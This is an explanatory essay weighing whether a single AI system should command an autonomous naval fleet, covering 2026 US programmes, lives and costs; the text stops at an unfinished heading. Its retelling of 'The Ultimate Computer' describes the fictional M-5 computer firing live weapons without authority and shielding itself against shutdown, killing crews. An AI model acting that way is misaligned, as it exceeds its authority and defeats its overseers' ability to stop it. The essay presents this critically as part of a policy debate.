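# Should a single AI system command an autonomous fleet? The arguments for and against

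## What it means to give one AI system command of a fleet

A fleet is a group of vessels that act under one plan. An uncrewed fleet has nobody aboard, so its orders could come from an officer ashore, a sailor on a ship nearby, or software. Giving one AI system command of the fleet means that it would direct every vessel and decide when they use their weapons.

Supporters argue that nobody drowns when a crewless vessel sinks, that vessels without crew quarters should be cheaper to build and run, and that software can react to dozens of events at once, before an officer has finished reading about the first. Opponents argue that combat requires human judgement and that nobody yet has good grounds to trust a machine with it. They add that no person could fairly be held responsible for a killing that a machine chose, that sailors and officers would lose their jobs, and that a single faulty controller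 could misdirect every vessel at once.

The dispute involves two separate decisions, whether to take people off the ships and whether to take people out of command, and much of the argument confuses them. A navy can do either without the other. An admiral can command empty ships by radio, and a crewed ship could in principle take its orders from a computer. *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time*, in The Maritime Executive, reports that the acting US Navy secretary, Hung Cao, said in October 2026 that his service had used underwater drones to clear mines from the Strait of Hormuz, and that the job would have been impossible in contested water without them. That is a strong reason to take people off minesweepers, but it doesn't support letting software decide whom to shoot.

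### Command, control and the words around them

The 2021 edition of the US Department of Defense's dictionary of military terms defines command as the authority that a commander "lawfully exercises over subordinates by virtue of rank or assignment". Software has no rank, although it could presumably be given an assignment, so a more concrete definition is more useful for fleets. Command is the authority to set aims, accept risks and order the use of force, together with the duty to answer for the result. Control is the narrower task of directing units to carry out the commander's decisions. An autopilot controls a ship in this sense without commanding it.

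An AI commander is an AI system that holds command of a force, not only control of it. It is also a single controller if its decisions bind every vessel and no second authority has to agree, unlike designs that spread decisions among the vessels.

Naval commanders have long delegated the fighting of a fleet to other officers, but delegating it to an AI system would be new. The department's dictionary defines a "composite warfare commander" as an officer to whom the officer in tactical command of a naval force may delegate some or all of the force's offensive and defensive functions. It also describes a kind of authority that cannot be delegated, which is held by the officers who head the combatant commands, the large organisations that the president sets up to run military operations. An AI commander at sea would therefore have human superiors at some level.

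A delegate has to know what the superior wants. Officers convey this through commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's aim and limits. Subordinates decide for themselves within those limits. This helps when the plan breaks down, because subordinates who know the purpose can keep acting without new orders.

In mission command, a superior gives subordinates a goal, resources and a time frame, and leaves the method to them. *ADP 6-0* (2019), the U.S. Army's doctrine manual on the subject, traces the practice to the reforms that followed Napoleon's defeat of the Prussian army at Jena. The reformers noticed that commanders in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did, and that they responded better to threats and opportunities when they could act on what they knew. The German drill regulations of 1888 made the practice official, after decades of debate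 and three wars.

Defenders of an AI commander can argue from this tradition that if a captain who has lost contact may act on the intent of her orders, so may software. But the army's manual says mission command works among people who are competent, trust one another and share an understanding of the situation, and the comparison assumes that software can meet these conditions. The German version also required leaders to adapt to what they saw, even if this meant breaking earlier instructions. The doctrine's ideal is a captain who departs from her orders to save the mission, which is roughly what critics fear software would do. The manual also calls war "a human endeavor" that machines cannot precisely control, though it offers little argument for this claim.

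Intent is the purpose of an operation. Rules of engagement are orders that bind any commander, human or AI, and set when, where and against whom a force may use its weapons. For example, they may allow a force to fire only on a vessel that has fired first, or only inside a declared zone.

A human is "in the loop" when a person must approve each action before the machine takes it, and "on the loop" when the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who heads the US Army's cyber command, told a conference on 12 October 2026 that all the work of his AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) had a human in the loop for the time being. MeriTalk also reported, in *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), that the command plans to watch the agents, retrain them where necessary and let them do more alone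 as they prove reliable. Having a human in the loop is therefore a setting that headquarters can change, even from one month to the next.

### Four degrees of delegation

There are several stages between a ship with an autopilot and a fleet under an AI commander, and people who argue about "autonomous fleets" often have different ones in mind. It helps to distinguish four of them.

1. Steering. The AI holds course, avoids collisions and keeps the machinery running. People decide where each vessel goes and what it does there.
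2. Tasking. A person tells the fleet what to do, and the AI divides the work among the vessels. The name for software of this type is an orchestrator.
3. Nominating targets. The AI picks out targets and proposes attacks, and a person approves or refuses each one.
4. Deciding on force. The AI decides whether to attack, what to attack and when. Nobody has to approve.

Only deciding on the use of force is command in the full sense. Steering and tasking are control. Nominating targets is advice, but it carries a good deal of weight, because an officer who sees only the targets the software selected cannot pick any others.

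Full command also requires more than firing weapons automatically. A gun that automatically shoots at incoming missiles decides to use force in a limited sense, but the officer who switched it on was responsible for weighing the risks. An AI commander would have to weigh the risks itself when deciding which merchant ship to leave unprotected, how many of its own vessels to lose, and whether to start a fight at all. Humans would probably still write its intent and rules of engagement, as they do for a human captain.

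A hypothetical example makes the differences easier to see. Forty uncrewed vessels guard a strait full of merchant ships. Someone jams the radio link between the fleet and the officers ashore, but the vessels can still communicate with one another at short range. An unidentified fast boat then turns towards a tanker. It may be carrying explosives, but it may equally be carrying smugglers, or fishermen whose radio is also jammed.

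Suppose the AI only steers. The officers ashore were supposed to make every decision except those about seamanship, and now they can make none. Each vessel holds its last station and moves only if the boat comes straight at it. Nobody decides whether to use force, so the boat gets through, which is a good outcome if it carries fishermen.

With tasking, the AI acts on an intent the officers set before the link went down, perhaps to meet and identify any craft that comes within a mile of a merchant ship. It sends three vessels, which sound their horns, train searchlights on the boat and move between it and the tanker. They don't fire, because that decision still belongs to a person who is out of reach.

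If the AI nominates targets, it may conclude that the boat is probably hostile and ask for permission to fire, but the request won't arrive if the link is jammed. What the vessels do next depends on a rule chosen beforehand. With a human in the loop, they hold fire until someone approves. With a human on the loop, the AI announces what it is about to do and goes ahead unless someone objects, which nobody can do while the link is down. **By jamming the link, an enemy can therefore choose when a fleet with a human on the loop starts deciding on force by itself**, even if no officer meant to give the AI command. The fleet's designers can prevent this by making the vessels hold fire whenever the link fails, but then the enemy can disarm them just by jamming it.

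Where the AI decides on force, the jamming changes very little. The AI warns the boat, rams it, shoots at it, or lets it pass and accepts the risk to the tanker. If it gets this wrong in either direction, people die, and none of them are aboard the fleet. Jamming cuts off a computer ashore just as it cuts off an officer ashore, so the example favours an AI commander only if its software runs aboard the vessels.

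### "The Ultimate Computer"

Most of this dispute appeared in "The Ultimate Computer", a *Star Trek* episode first broadcast on American television on 8 March 1968. The episode is about a computer that takes over a warship.

The starship *Enterprise* receives orders to test the M-5, a machine that Dr Richard Daystrom designed to handle all of a ship's functions without human help. At first it runs the ship faster and more efficiently than the crew, and in a first drill it beats two other starships. The commodore in charge of the exercise jokingly calls the captain, James Kirk, "Captain Dunsel", after cadet slang for a part that serves no useful purpose.

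Then the M-5 changes course without orders and destroys a passing uncrewed freighter with live torpedoes. Kirk orders it offline, but it has put a force field around itself, and an engineer dies when it seizes a new power supply. Four starships arrive for a second drill, and the M-5, which has cut off communications, fires on them at full power, killing 53 people on one ship and everyone on another. Kirk finally gets the machine to accept that it has committed murder, against its purpose of protecting lives, and it shuts itself down, crippling the *Enterprise*. By then the commodore has permission to destroy the ship. Kirk lets it drift with its shields down, and the commodore, who has received no message, infers that the ship is no longer a threat and calls off his attack.

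In the *Star Trek* episode "The Ultimate Computer", a captain feels useless when a computer called the M-5 runs his ship. People trust the computer because of tests in which nothing was at stake, the switch to turn it off stops working, and an officer holds fire on a hunch. The script also separates the decision to give a computer command from the decision to remove the crew. The *Enterprise* still has people aboard while the M-5 runs it, and the only target the M-5 hits without killing anyone is a freighter with no crew.

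On the scale above, though, the M-5 took more authority than it was given. Starfleet, the service that owns the ship, let it steer and fight a mock battle, but never gave it authority over live weapons. A machine that stayed strictly within its authority and fought better than the captain would be a harder case for opponents of AI command, while supporters would have more trouble with one that stayed within its authority and killed the wrong people. Neither case arises in the episode, because the script has the M-5 go mad. The M-5 also ran only one ship, whereas the proposal concerns dozens.

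### How far armed forces had gone by late 2026

The vessel that drew the most attention in autumn 2026 belongs at the bottom of the scale. Cao announced on 14 October that an uncrewed surface vessel had deployed with the carrier *Theodore Roosevelt* and its escorts, the first of its size to go out with an American carrier group. The Straits Times, citing a person familiar with the ship, identified it as the Seahawk, a 145-ton, 42-metre vessel built by the contractor Leidos (*Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first*, 2026). The Straits Times dates the carrier's departure from San Diego to late September, and The Maritime Executive dates it to 8 October.

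Leidos designed the Seahawk to navigate by itself and to run for months without maintenance or a crew. According to Breaking Defense, its job is to support submarine hunting and monitor movement at sea. The same outlet notes that the Navy sent four uncrewed ships to the western Pacific in 2023, so what is new is which ships the Seahawk sails with.

The Navy probably delegates nothing beyond steering on this deployment. According to Leidos in The Straits Times, the carrier's own personnel operated the Seahawk during a large exercise near Hawaii earlier in the year. A Navy photograph from April (Plummer, 2026, *Theodore Roosevelt Carrier Strike Group Trains with Unmanned Surface Vessel*) shows a chief petty officer from an uncrewed-vessel division at the controls of a surveillance system aboard the carrier.

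It is less clear whether the Seahawk is armed. It carried no weapons when the Navy took delivery in 2021, and The Maritime Executive reports that the Navy has not disclosed how it is equipped now. "Imagine having more guns out there," Cao told his audience. Guns would change what the Seahawk can do, but the question of who decides to fire them would remain. According to an older article from CIMSEC, a forum for naval debate, the Navy's position is that humans will control any uncrewed ship with missiles and guns. The article predicts that they will do so from crewed ships nearby.

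The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator is meant to handle tasking by turning a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into instructions for many vehicles from different makers. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, is running a contest for the software with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). The unit's announcement, *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), opened the contest on 13 January with prizes of up to $100 million. Firms compete in rounds of rising difficulty, and those that fail a round drop out. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*, evaluators test the entries live and assess whether each one reduces the operator's workload and can integrate a range of vehicles.

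Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that by 19 November the department was describing a program that lets a single operator direct a mixed fleet across several domains, such as sea and air. The department had published no results and said it would publish them when the contest ends. People outside the program therefore do not yet know what the software achieves.

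Formally, the orchestrator leaves command with the operator. Lt. Gen. Frank Donovan, who led the warfare group when the contest opened, called the human "the ethical decision maker", who must always understand what the system is doing and why. He also wanted operators to describe the effects, limits, timing and priorities they want in plain language, which would give the software somewhat more to decide. The Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon’s drone swarm competition* quotes one of the Pentagon's sample orders, "Move all USV pods 5 kilometers east", which tells uncrewed surface vessels (USVs) where to go and leaves the software almost nothing to decide. The more an operator talks in effects, the more of the method the software has to choose. If the order were "Keep fast boats away from the tankers", the software would have to decide a great deal, including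 how roughly to treat a boat in the strait that may be full of fishermen.

People familiar with the contest told Bloomberg, in a report the Los Angeles Times republished, that OpenAI's model would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions and would have no part in operating the swarm, handling weapons or choosing targets. Several said that even some defence officials were alarmed at the prospect of chatbots in weapons platforms and wanted generative AI limited to translation. But the Pentagon's outline of the contest includes later stages that cover "target-related awareness and sharing" and, at the end, "launch to termination". Awareness of targets comes close to nominating them. The last phrase could mean following a drone from take-off to either landing or impact, and under either reading, it is unclear who approves a strike.

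Agent Network, which the Pentagon announced on 25 June 2026, nominates, or something very near it. It is a set of AI agents that scan intelligence and operational systems without pause and put options before commanders within seconds. The Department of War, in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, insists that it "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.)

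The claim about striking is clear enough, but the claim about selecting depends on what counts as selection. MeriTalk reports that the network will recommend courses of action, that "predictive targeting" is among its first uses, and that humans will keep "supervisory roles". A supervisor does not necessarily approve each item, so this wording fits a human on the loop at least as well as a human in the loop. The department promises the stricter arrangement, a human in the loop, in its own release. Agent Network advises headquarters and does not steer vessels, so it would need an orchestrator beneath it for the two together to resemble a fleet controller.

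People outside Agent Network have raised doubts about both the models and the ability of people to keep track of them. Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, argued in July 2025 that a language model performs a limited amount of computation for each fragment of text, and must therefore go wrong on tasks that require more computation than it can perform. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) presents this argument alongside the view of Illia Pashkov, founder of SINT Labs, who has watched such systems compress weeks of analysis into an afternoon. Sikka's argument establishes that a limit exists, but not whether targeting exceeds it. An intelligence security official in the department, who does not work on Agent Network, told Defense One that so many offices are building their own agents that tracking how each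 one performs is a major challenge, and governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

Despite its name, the Autonomous Warfare Command is far from the proposal to put a single AI system in command of a fleet. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026. A four-star officer will lead it, the target date is 1 October 2027, and the department still needs legislation from Congress, according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Until then, a team called Project Agincourt is to prepare for the command by bringing operators and engineers together in fast cycles of buying and adapting.

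The "command" in Autowarcom means an organisation under one individual. It will be staffed by people, and Hegseth has promised them new career paths. It doesn't belong on the scale of delegation, although it may well use systems from every part of that scale. Creating it is a large step for the Pentagon, which has 11 combatant commands and last added one in 2019, according to The Korea Times's *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. US Southern Command already has a smaller body with almost the same name, and MeriTalk's *Hegseth Signals New Autonomous Warfare Sub Unified Command* describes its work as countering cartels and responding to disasters.

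None of these American programmes, as their sponsors describe them, lets an AI decide on force, and one that did would also have to reckon with US rules on autonomous weapons and the targeting doctrine of 2026. Elsewhere the best-known experience is Ukraine's. The Korea Times cites an estimate that drones account for about 70% of Russian casualties, and credits them with letting a force strike from a distance at less risk to its aircrews. The figure shows how far people have moved away from the target. It does not show that they have given up the decision to hit it. Adm. Daryl Caudle, the US Navy's senior officer, doubts that the Ukrainian experience transfers easily to an ocean, and challenged his listeners at a symposium in Venice to try the same thing across 5,000 nautical miles of the Pacific, as Shephard Media reports in *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?*

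In Europe, the Spanish shipbuilder Navantia has set out plans for a 75-metre uncrewed vessel, and Kongsberg Maritime and Thales UK are offering the Royal Navy uncrewed submarine hunters by the end of the decade, though the navy has yet to set a requirement for them. These proposals would take people off ships, and a buyer could place the vessels at any of the four degrees. China and the United States are the main drivers of advanced AI, and security experts in both have called for limits on its military use. Either country may have gone further in private than its public statements show, because an armed force that had let software decide whether to fire would have good reasons not to announce it.

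## Whether it saves lives

The best-known argument for an autonomous fleet is that it would save lives. In steps, it runs like this:

1. Crews die at sea, in battle and in accidents.
2. A state must not expose its own people to needless risk.
3. A fleet under an AI commander exposes fewer of them than a crewed fleet does.
4. The state should therefore give an AI system command of its fleet.

The first premise is hardly in doubt. An equipment failure sank the American submarine *Thresher* in 1963, as the U.S. Naval Institute's *Don't Be Afraid of the Robots* notes, and 17 sailors died in 2017 when two destroyers collided with merchant ships. In the war with Iran, the United States lost at least seven crewed aircraft between February and early June 2026, according to TWZ's *AH-64 Apache Crew Rescued By Drone Boat After Going Down*. Rescuing crews also puts other people in danger. After Iran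 shot down an American fighter over its territory, hundreds of people and dozens of aircraft helped recover the two crew members, Stars and Stripes (2026) reports.

Bradley Strawser (2010), in *Moral predators*, gave a philosophical version of the second premise, which he called the principle of unnecessary risk. Other things being equal, a commander who orders someone to pursue a good goal must not choose a means that exposes that person to a risk of death, unless the risk helps to achieve the goal in a way that no safer means could. An army that owns a bomb-disposal robot, for example, needs a good reason to send a soldier instead.

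Strawser attached conditions to this. The goal must be good, and the means must not violate the demands of justice or make the world worse. An essay in The Brooklyn Rail (2016) similarly argues that putting troops at needless risk is negligent, but that the duty to protect them is less compelling if their orders serve an unjust aim. Desperado Philosophy's blog post *Moral Predators* criticizes Strawser, arguing that drone killings without court oversight don't meet his condition about justice.

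Strawser was writing about aircraft that people fly by remote control. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014) quotes him describing them as one more step in a long history of moving warriors away from their foes. That history gives no reason to replace the remote pilot, who is already out of danger. In 2015, Strawser, Duncan Purves and Ryan Jenkins co-wrote a paper against autonomous weapons.

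### Which fleet to compare it with

The third premise is true, but it isn't a reason to choose an AI commander over officers ashore. Those officers can also command empty vessels, and removing the crews saves their lives just as well under either kind of command.

A single AI commander could still save people whose lives depend on how well the fleet is commanded. For example, a slow decision could leave merchant sailors unprotected, and a bad one could kill fishermen. The AI might also save operators who would otherwise control the fleet from crewed ships nearby, although a satellite link would let them stay at home while it works.

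Advocates often treat removing the crew and handing command to an AI as one idea. Paul Lwin, who heads the boat maker HavocAI, told Defense News that "with autonomous systems, you want to remove humans from danger", and also that people's only role in his boats' work is to assign them tasks. The boats keep people out of danger only because they carry no crew. The Naval Institute's 2019 post separates the two benefits, listing lower human risk among the advantages of autonomous vessels but calling faster decisions the greatest one.

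Ukraine's campaign in the Black Sea shows how much a country can do with uncrewed boats and human commanders. Ukraine scuttled its flagship early in the 2022 invasion and had almost no warships left. Operators ashore then steered explosive boats into Russian ships by satellite link, watching through the boats' cameras. In February and March 2024, boats of one type, the Magura V5, sank a missile corvette, a landing ship and a patrol ship within about five weeks. By then, Russia had moved much of its fleet from Crimea to ports farther east. *US Army Apache Shot Down, Unmanned Boat Rescues Crew* (Lu, 2026) reports that a Magura V5 also shot down a Russian helicopter in December 2024, and that this was the first aircraft destroyed by a sea drone. No Ukrainian sailors were at risk aboard the boats, and people planned the attacks and chose the targets. The campaign is strong evidence for taking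 crews off boats, but it provides no support for AI command.

### The rescue off Oman

On 8 June 2026, an American Apache helicopter went down off Oman, near the Strait of Hormuz, and an uncrewed boat picked up its two crew members. US Central Command, which oversees American forces in the Middle East, said in *U.S. Army Crew Safely Rescued After Helicopter Lost at Sea* (2026) that American forces rescued both soldiers within about two hours and that the regional naval command and the 82nd Airborne Division led the effort. The statement doesn't mention the boat, and the only hint of it is the name of Task Force 59, the Navy's drone unit in Bahrain, among the supporting units.

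Capt. Tim Hawkins, the command's spokesman, said in DefenseScoop's *Autonomous Corsair maritime drone rescues US military pilots after crash near Oman* (2026) that the boat was a Corsair, a 24-foot vessel made by the Texas company Saronic. He said it carried the pilots to another spot on the water, where a helicopter hoisted them up. A US official said in ABC News' *Unmanned drone boat rescues 2 US crew members after helicopter downed* (2026) that the boat had located the two soldiers, who were then able to board it.

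It is less clear how much the boat did unaided. The OECD's *AI-Enabled Drone Boat Rescues Downed US Pilots Near Oman* (2026), a machine-written summary in a database of AI incidents, claims that the boat found and rescued the pilots "autonomously". But military officials told American media that an operator had piloted it remotely, according to AFP's *Drone rescue highlights US Navy's autonomous push*. The officials' version is more credible, and it fits the usual practice with these boats, in which human operators stay in the loop over a datalink, as TWZ's *This Is The Corsair Drone Boat That Plucked The Downed Apache Crew* explains. Saronic does advertise that a Corsair can identify and follow targets by itself, even without communications, and TWZ thinks this ability would have helped find the crew. Most likely, software helped to spot the two people in the water while a person steered.

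People also decided to send the boat. Hawkins said that in a rescue "you utilize the best asset that is the closest and the quickest", and that the military had practised something similar in exercises. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told AFP he was surprised because the boats do surveillance and aren't necessarily equipped for rescue.

The boat's second rescue came on 4 December, when an F-16 pilot ejected near the coast of Oman. Khaleej Times' *US F-16 pilot in good condition after fighter jet downed near Iran* (2026) reports that a person familiar with the matter told Reuters a Corsair had picked him up. Sky News Arabia's *قارب مسيّر ينقذ طياراً أميركياً.. هكذا تطور الإنقاذ في الحرب* points out that the boat was part of a larger operation both times, and that the maker's specifications don't show how anyone steered it in December.

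These rescues are a good reason to own uncrewed boats, which can go first into water where a helicopter might be shot down. But a badly wounded pilot may be unable to climb in, and there is no medic aboard to treat him. The rescues provide almost no evidence for putting an AI in command, because the boats made none of the decisions that an AI commander would make.

### Machines without fear or anger

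So if AI command saves lives, it must do so through better decisions. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, made the best-known case for this in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), arguing that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers and so harm fewer civilians. A robot has no need to protect itself, so it can wait to fire until it is clear that someone is hostile. It feels no fear or anger, and it needn't dismiss new information that contradicts a first impression, as people under stress tend to do.

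Much of his evidence is about people, including a 2006 survey of American soldiers and marines in Iraq by an Army medical team. About one in ten admitted to unnecessarily hitting civilians or damaging their property, and fewer than half agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. The survey shows that human conduct could be much better, but not that a machine would behave better. Software without anger can still mistake a fishing boat for an attacker, and if the mistake comes from its training, the software may repeat it with every boat of that type.

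The direct test would compare civilian deaths under AI command with those under human command in similar fighting. No such comparison seems to be public, and one is hardly possible because no navy acknowledges having an AI commander. Arkin himself has supported a moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons until they can meet his standard.

His reasoning also suits a foot patrol better than a fleet. Many of the soldiers in Iraq had lost friends to fighters who looked like the civilians around them. A naval officer mostly sees tracks on a screen, and her worst mistakes are more likely to come from haste and misreading, as when an American cruiser shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. If she commands uncrewed vessels from shore, she isn't in danger and can let the unidentified boat in the strait come close before deciding what to do. **Taking the crew off the ships therefore provides much of the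 patience Arkin hoped to get from a robot.** An AI commander could still improve on an officer who is tired, angry or slow, but that benefit has to be weighed against the new mistakes software makes.

### Who carries the risk instead

Paul Kahn, a law professor at Yale, objected to fighting without risk in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002). Soldiers are allowed to kill enemy soldiers who have done nothing wrong, such as conscripts. Kahn traces this permission to self-defence, because each side threatens the other. If one side is completely safe, he argues, it isn't defending itself and loses that permission. Its use of force is then more like policing, and police can't shoot people just for wearing an enemy uniform. The paradox is that a state has good reason to protect its forces, but the safer they are, the weaker their right to kill becomes.

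One reply is that armies have never owed their enemies a fair chance. A gun crew that outranges the enemy's guns doesn't have to move closer. People may also kill in defence of others, and in the strait the tankers' crews are in danger even if the fleet's owners are not. So Kahn's argument is strongest when a safe fleet attacks people who threaten nobody. It also doesn't help us choose between an AI commander and an admiral ashore, because the admiral is just as safe.

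Kahn also worried that an enemy who can't reach any sailors may attack civilians instead. A state may also protect its own forces at the expense of civilians on the other side. During NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999, pilots flew high for much of the campaign to avoid air defences. NATO lost nobody to enemy fire, while Human Rights Watch counted about 500 civilian deaths, though it is disputed how many would have been prevented if the pilots had flown lower.

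Uncrewed vessels could reduce that second problem. NATO's aircraft flew high because they carried pilots. A navy can order an uncrewed boat to go close, sound its horn and accept the first shot. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, argue that the crucial moral question about killer robots is whether they redistribute risk fairly, and that some of them would. Whether an autonomous fleet does so will depend largely on its rules of engagement. A navy that is short of vessels may prefer to have them shoot early rather than risk losing them, even with nobody aboard.

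None of this protects civilians from an enemy that retaliates against them because it can't reach anyone else. If the officers commanding the fleet work in an office near a town, the enemy may even have a lawful target there.

### Whether war becomes easier to start

The most serious objection is that governments will use force more often when none of their own people die. A fleet that makes each fight less deadly could then kill more people overall.

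Expected deaths are the chance that a state uses force multiplied by the number of people killed if it does. For example, if a state with a crewed fleet has a 10% chance of using force in a crisis, and doing so would kill 60 of its own crew and 40 other people, expected deaths are 10. Removing the crews leaves only the 40 other deaths, so expected deaths fall to 4. If the state then becomes 2.5 times as likely to use force, expected deaths return to 10.

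| Fleet | Chance of force | Expected deaths, own crew | Expected deaths, others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed | 10% | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Uncrewed, same readiness to fight | 10% | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Uncrewed, 2.5 times as ready | 25% | 0 | 10 | 10 |

If deaths per use of force fall by a fraction *r*, total deaths return to their earlier level once the state uses force 1/(1 − *r*) times as often as before. With a 90% cut, the state would have to use force ten times as often to cancel the gain.

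The first and last rows have the same total number of deaths, but different people die. In the last row, the state loses nobody, but 2.5 times as many enemies and civilians die. A government that counts only its own dead will therefore consider the uncrewed fleet a success no matter how often it fights.

Supporters can answer that some uses of force prevent deaths. If the fast boat in the strait is carrying explosives, doing nothing may kill a tanker's crew, and the formula above leaves those deaths out. A fleet ready to act may also deter attacks. Strawser's principle makes a related assumption, because it applies only to good goals. These replies are fair, but they depend on governments using their new freedom mainly for good purposes.

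It is hard to test whether governments really become readier to fight. Critics point to Pakistan, where the US carried out more than 400 drone strikes between 2004 and 2018 without being at war with the country. The US probably wouldn't have sent crewed bombers as often, but nobody knows what it would have done instead. James Walsh and Marcus Schulzke ran survey experiments on Americans for *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018) and found that drones did affect support for military action, though in more complicated ways than critics had assumed. But leaders decide whether to order strikes, and they may be more or less cautious than voters.

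There is also evidence that uncrewed vehicles make a crisis easier to contain. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg had players respond to the loss of an aircraft, and they escalated less when it had nobody aboard. He expects drones to make it easier both to start an operation and to stop short of a wider conflict.

Two incidents near the Strait of Hormuz fit his finding. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump approved strikes in return, then called them off, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In June 2026 he said that Iran had shot down the Apache, and this time strikes went ahead, although he had announced that both pilots were "safe and uninjured", as Al-Monitor (2026) reports. The comparison is imperfect because by 2026 the two countries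 had been at war and were observing a shaky ceasefire. Still, it suggests that putting people in danger can lead to more violence even when they survive. Rescuing them may help a little. Analysts thought that the F-16 pilot's safe return in December had reduced the risk of escalation, according to Infokava's *US F-16 goes down near the Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

On 12 July, about five weeks after the Corsair was used in a rescue, three of the boats struck a submarine and ship maintenance facility at the Iranian naval base of Bandar Abbas. gCaptain's *U.S. Navy Sea Drones Make Combat Debut in Operations Near Hormuz* (2026) describes this as the first American use of sea drones in combat. Fighter aircraft and warships took part in the same wave of strikes, so the United States was clearly willing to attack with crews at risk. The boats may have made it easier to include a well-defended harbour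 among the targets, but the attack isn't evidence that they made war more likely.

All of this evidence concerns vehicles under human command, and an AI commander has a much smaller margin for error. Suppose the uncrewed fleet in the table kills 40 people each time the state uses force, and an AI commander's better decisions reduce this to 36. Using force about 11% more often would cancel that gain. That could happen even if politicians were no more willing to use force, for example if the AI misread a rival's fleet and the two sides' machines began responding to each other.

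## Whether it saves money

Running a weapon system has historically accounted for about 70% of its lifetime cost, according to *Weapon System Sustainment* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. In 2003 GAO found that the crew was the largest single cost over a ship's life. Supporters of uncrewed fleets expect to save a lot because a vessel with nobody aboard needs no berths, food or fresh water. Supporters of an AI commander add that software can direct another vessel at almost no extra cost, whereas a human staff has to grow with the fleet.

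Removing the crew and removing the commander save very different amounts, so it's worth working them out separately.

### What the vessels cost

The natural comparison is with the Arleigh Burke-class destroyers, which make up the largest part of the US surface fleet. In the 2020 fiscal year, each cost an average of $80.5 million to run, including $24.7 million for maintenance. Each has a crew of about 340, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *The U.S. Military's Force Structure* (2016). A new one costs roughly $2.5 billion. The price rose 16% after inflation between 2024 and 2025, according to Labs (2026) in *Challenges Facing the Navy's and Coast Guard's Shipbuilding Programs*. Shipyards now need nine or ten years to build a destroyer, up from five or six in the 2000s.

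The Navy's main uncrewed purchase is the medium unmanned surface vessel, or MUSV. In written answers to senators, quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Charting a Path for an Unmanned U.S. Navy Fleet*, Adm. Caudle called it low-cost, easy to mass-produce and cheap enough to lose. Defense One's *Drone boats make debut in Navy’s 30-year shipbuilding plan* (2026) reports that the Navy wants 47 of them by 2031. Shephard Media's *US Navy’s MUSV programme could lay the USV procurement blueprint* puts planned spending on them at $3.11 billion, or about $66 million each. The first three may cost less, at $171 million together, or about $57 million each, according to ExecutiveBiz.

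Larger vessels are much more expensive. In 2024 the Navy expected to pay $497.6 million for its first large unmanned surface vessel and about $330 million for each of the next five, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface and Undersea* (2024). The Navy never bought these vessels. In 2025 it merged the large and medium programmes, and in 2026 it cancelled the merged programme and opened a competition for medium vessels that companies had already developed.

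| Vessel | Price | Crew | Yearly running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arleigh Burke destroyer | about $2.5 billion | about 340 | $80.5 million |
| Large uncrewed vessel (2024 plan) | about $330 million after the first | none | no public figure found |
| Medium uncrewed vessel (2026 plan) | about $66 million | none | no public figure found |

The gaps in the last column matter a great deal because anyone comparing the vessels has to estimate their running costs. In *Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels*, Gassler and Trinque (2026) told a Senate subcommittee on the Navy's behalf that uncrewed systems are cost-effective, but their written statement contains no running costs.

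### What one destroyer's budget would run

One way to estimate the medium vessel's running cost is to apply GAO's 70% share of lifetime cost. If the $66 million price is the other 30%, running the vessel would cost about $154 million over its life. If it lasts 20 years, that is $7.7 million a year, so the $80.5 million a year that runs one destroyer would run about ten medium vessels.

This is a rough estimate. The 70% share comes from past weapon systems, most of which had people aboard, so it may be too high for a vessel with no crew. It may also be too low, because nobody has yet kept dozens of these vessels at sea for years. The table shows what happens if the true cost is half or double the estimate. Its last column gives the cost of a fleet of forty, like the one guarding the strait in the earlier example.

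| Assumed yearly cost per vessel | Vessels for $80.5 million a year | Yearly cost of forty |
|---|---|---|
| $3.85 million | about 21 | $154 million |
| $7.7 million | about 10 | $308 million |
| $15.4 million | about 5 | $616 million |

The destroyer figure is in 2021 dollars, and adjusting it for inflation would raise the number of vessels in the middle column by perhaps a fifth. Spreading the purchase price over each ship's life also favors the uncrewed vessels. If the destroyer lasts 38 years, its purchase and running costs come to about $146 million a year, compared with $11 million for the medium vessel, so one destroyer costs about as much as 13 medium vessels.

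Even so, a navy could easily spend more this way, because each vessel is cheap but the plan is to have many. The price of one destroyer would buy 38 medium vessels, but on the middle estimate, running 40 of them would cost nearly as much as running four destroyers.

Ten medium vessels also can't do everything a destroyer does. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026) quotes a press report that expected the merged programme's vessels to carry a container launcher with four missile cells. Ten vessels with one launcher each would have 40 cells, while a destroyer has at least 90, along with a powerful radar and a crew who can board a suspicious ship. Ten vessels in ten places may be worth more than one destroyer for watching a strait, but probably not for shooting down a large missile attack.

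### How much comes from removing the commander

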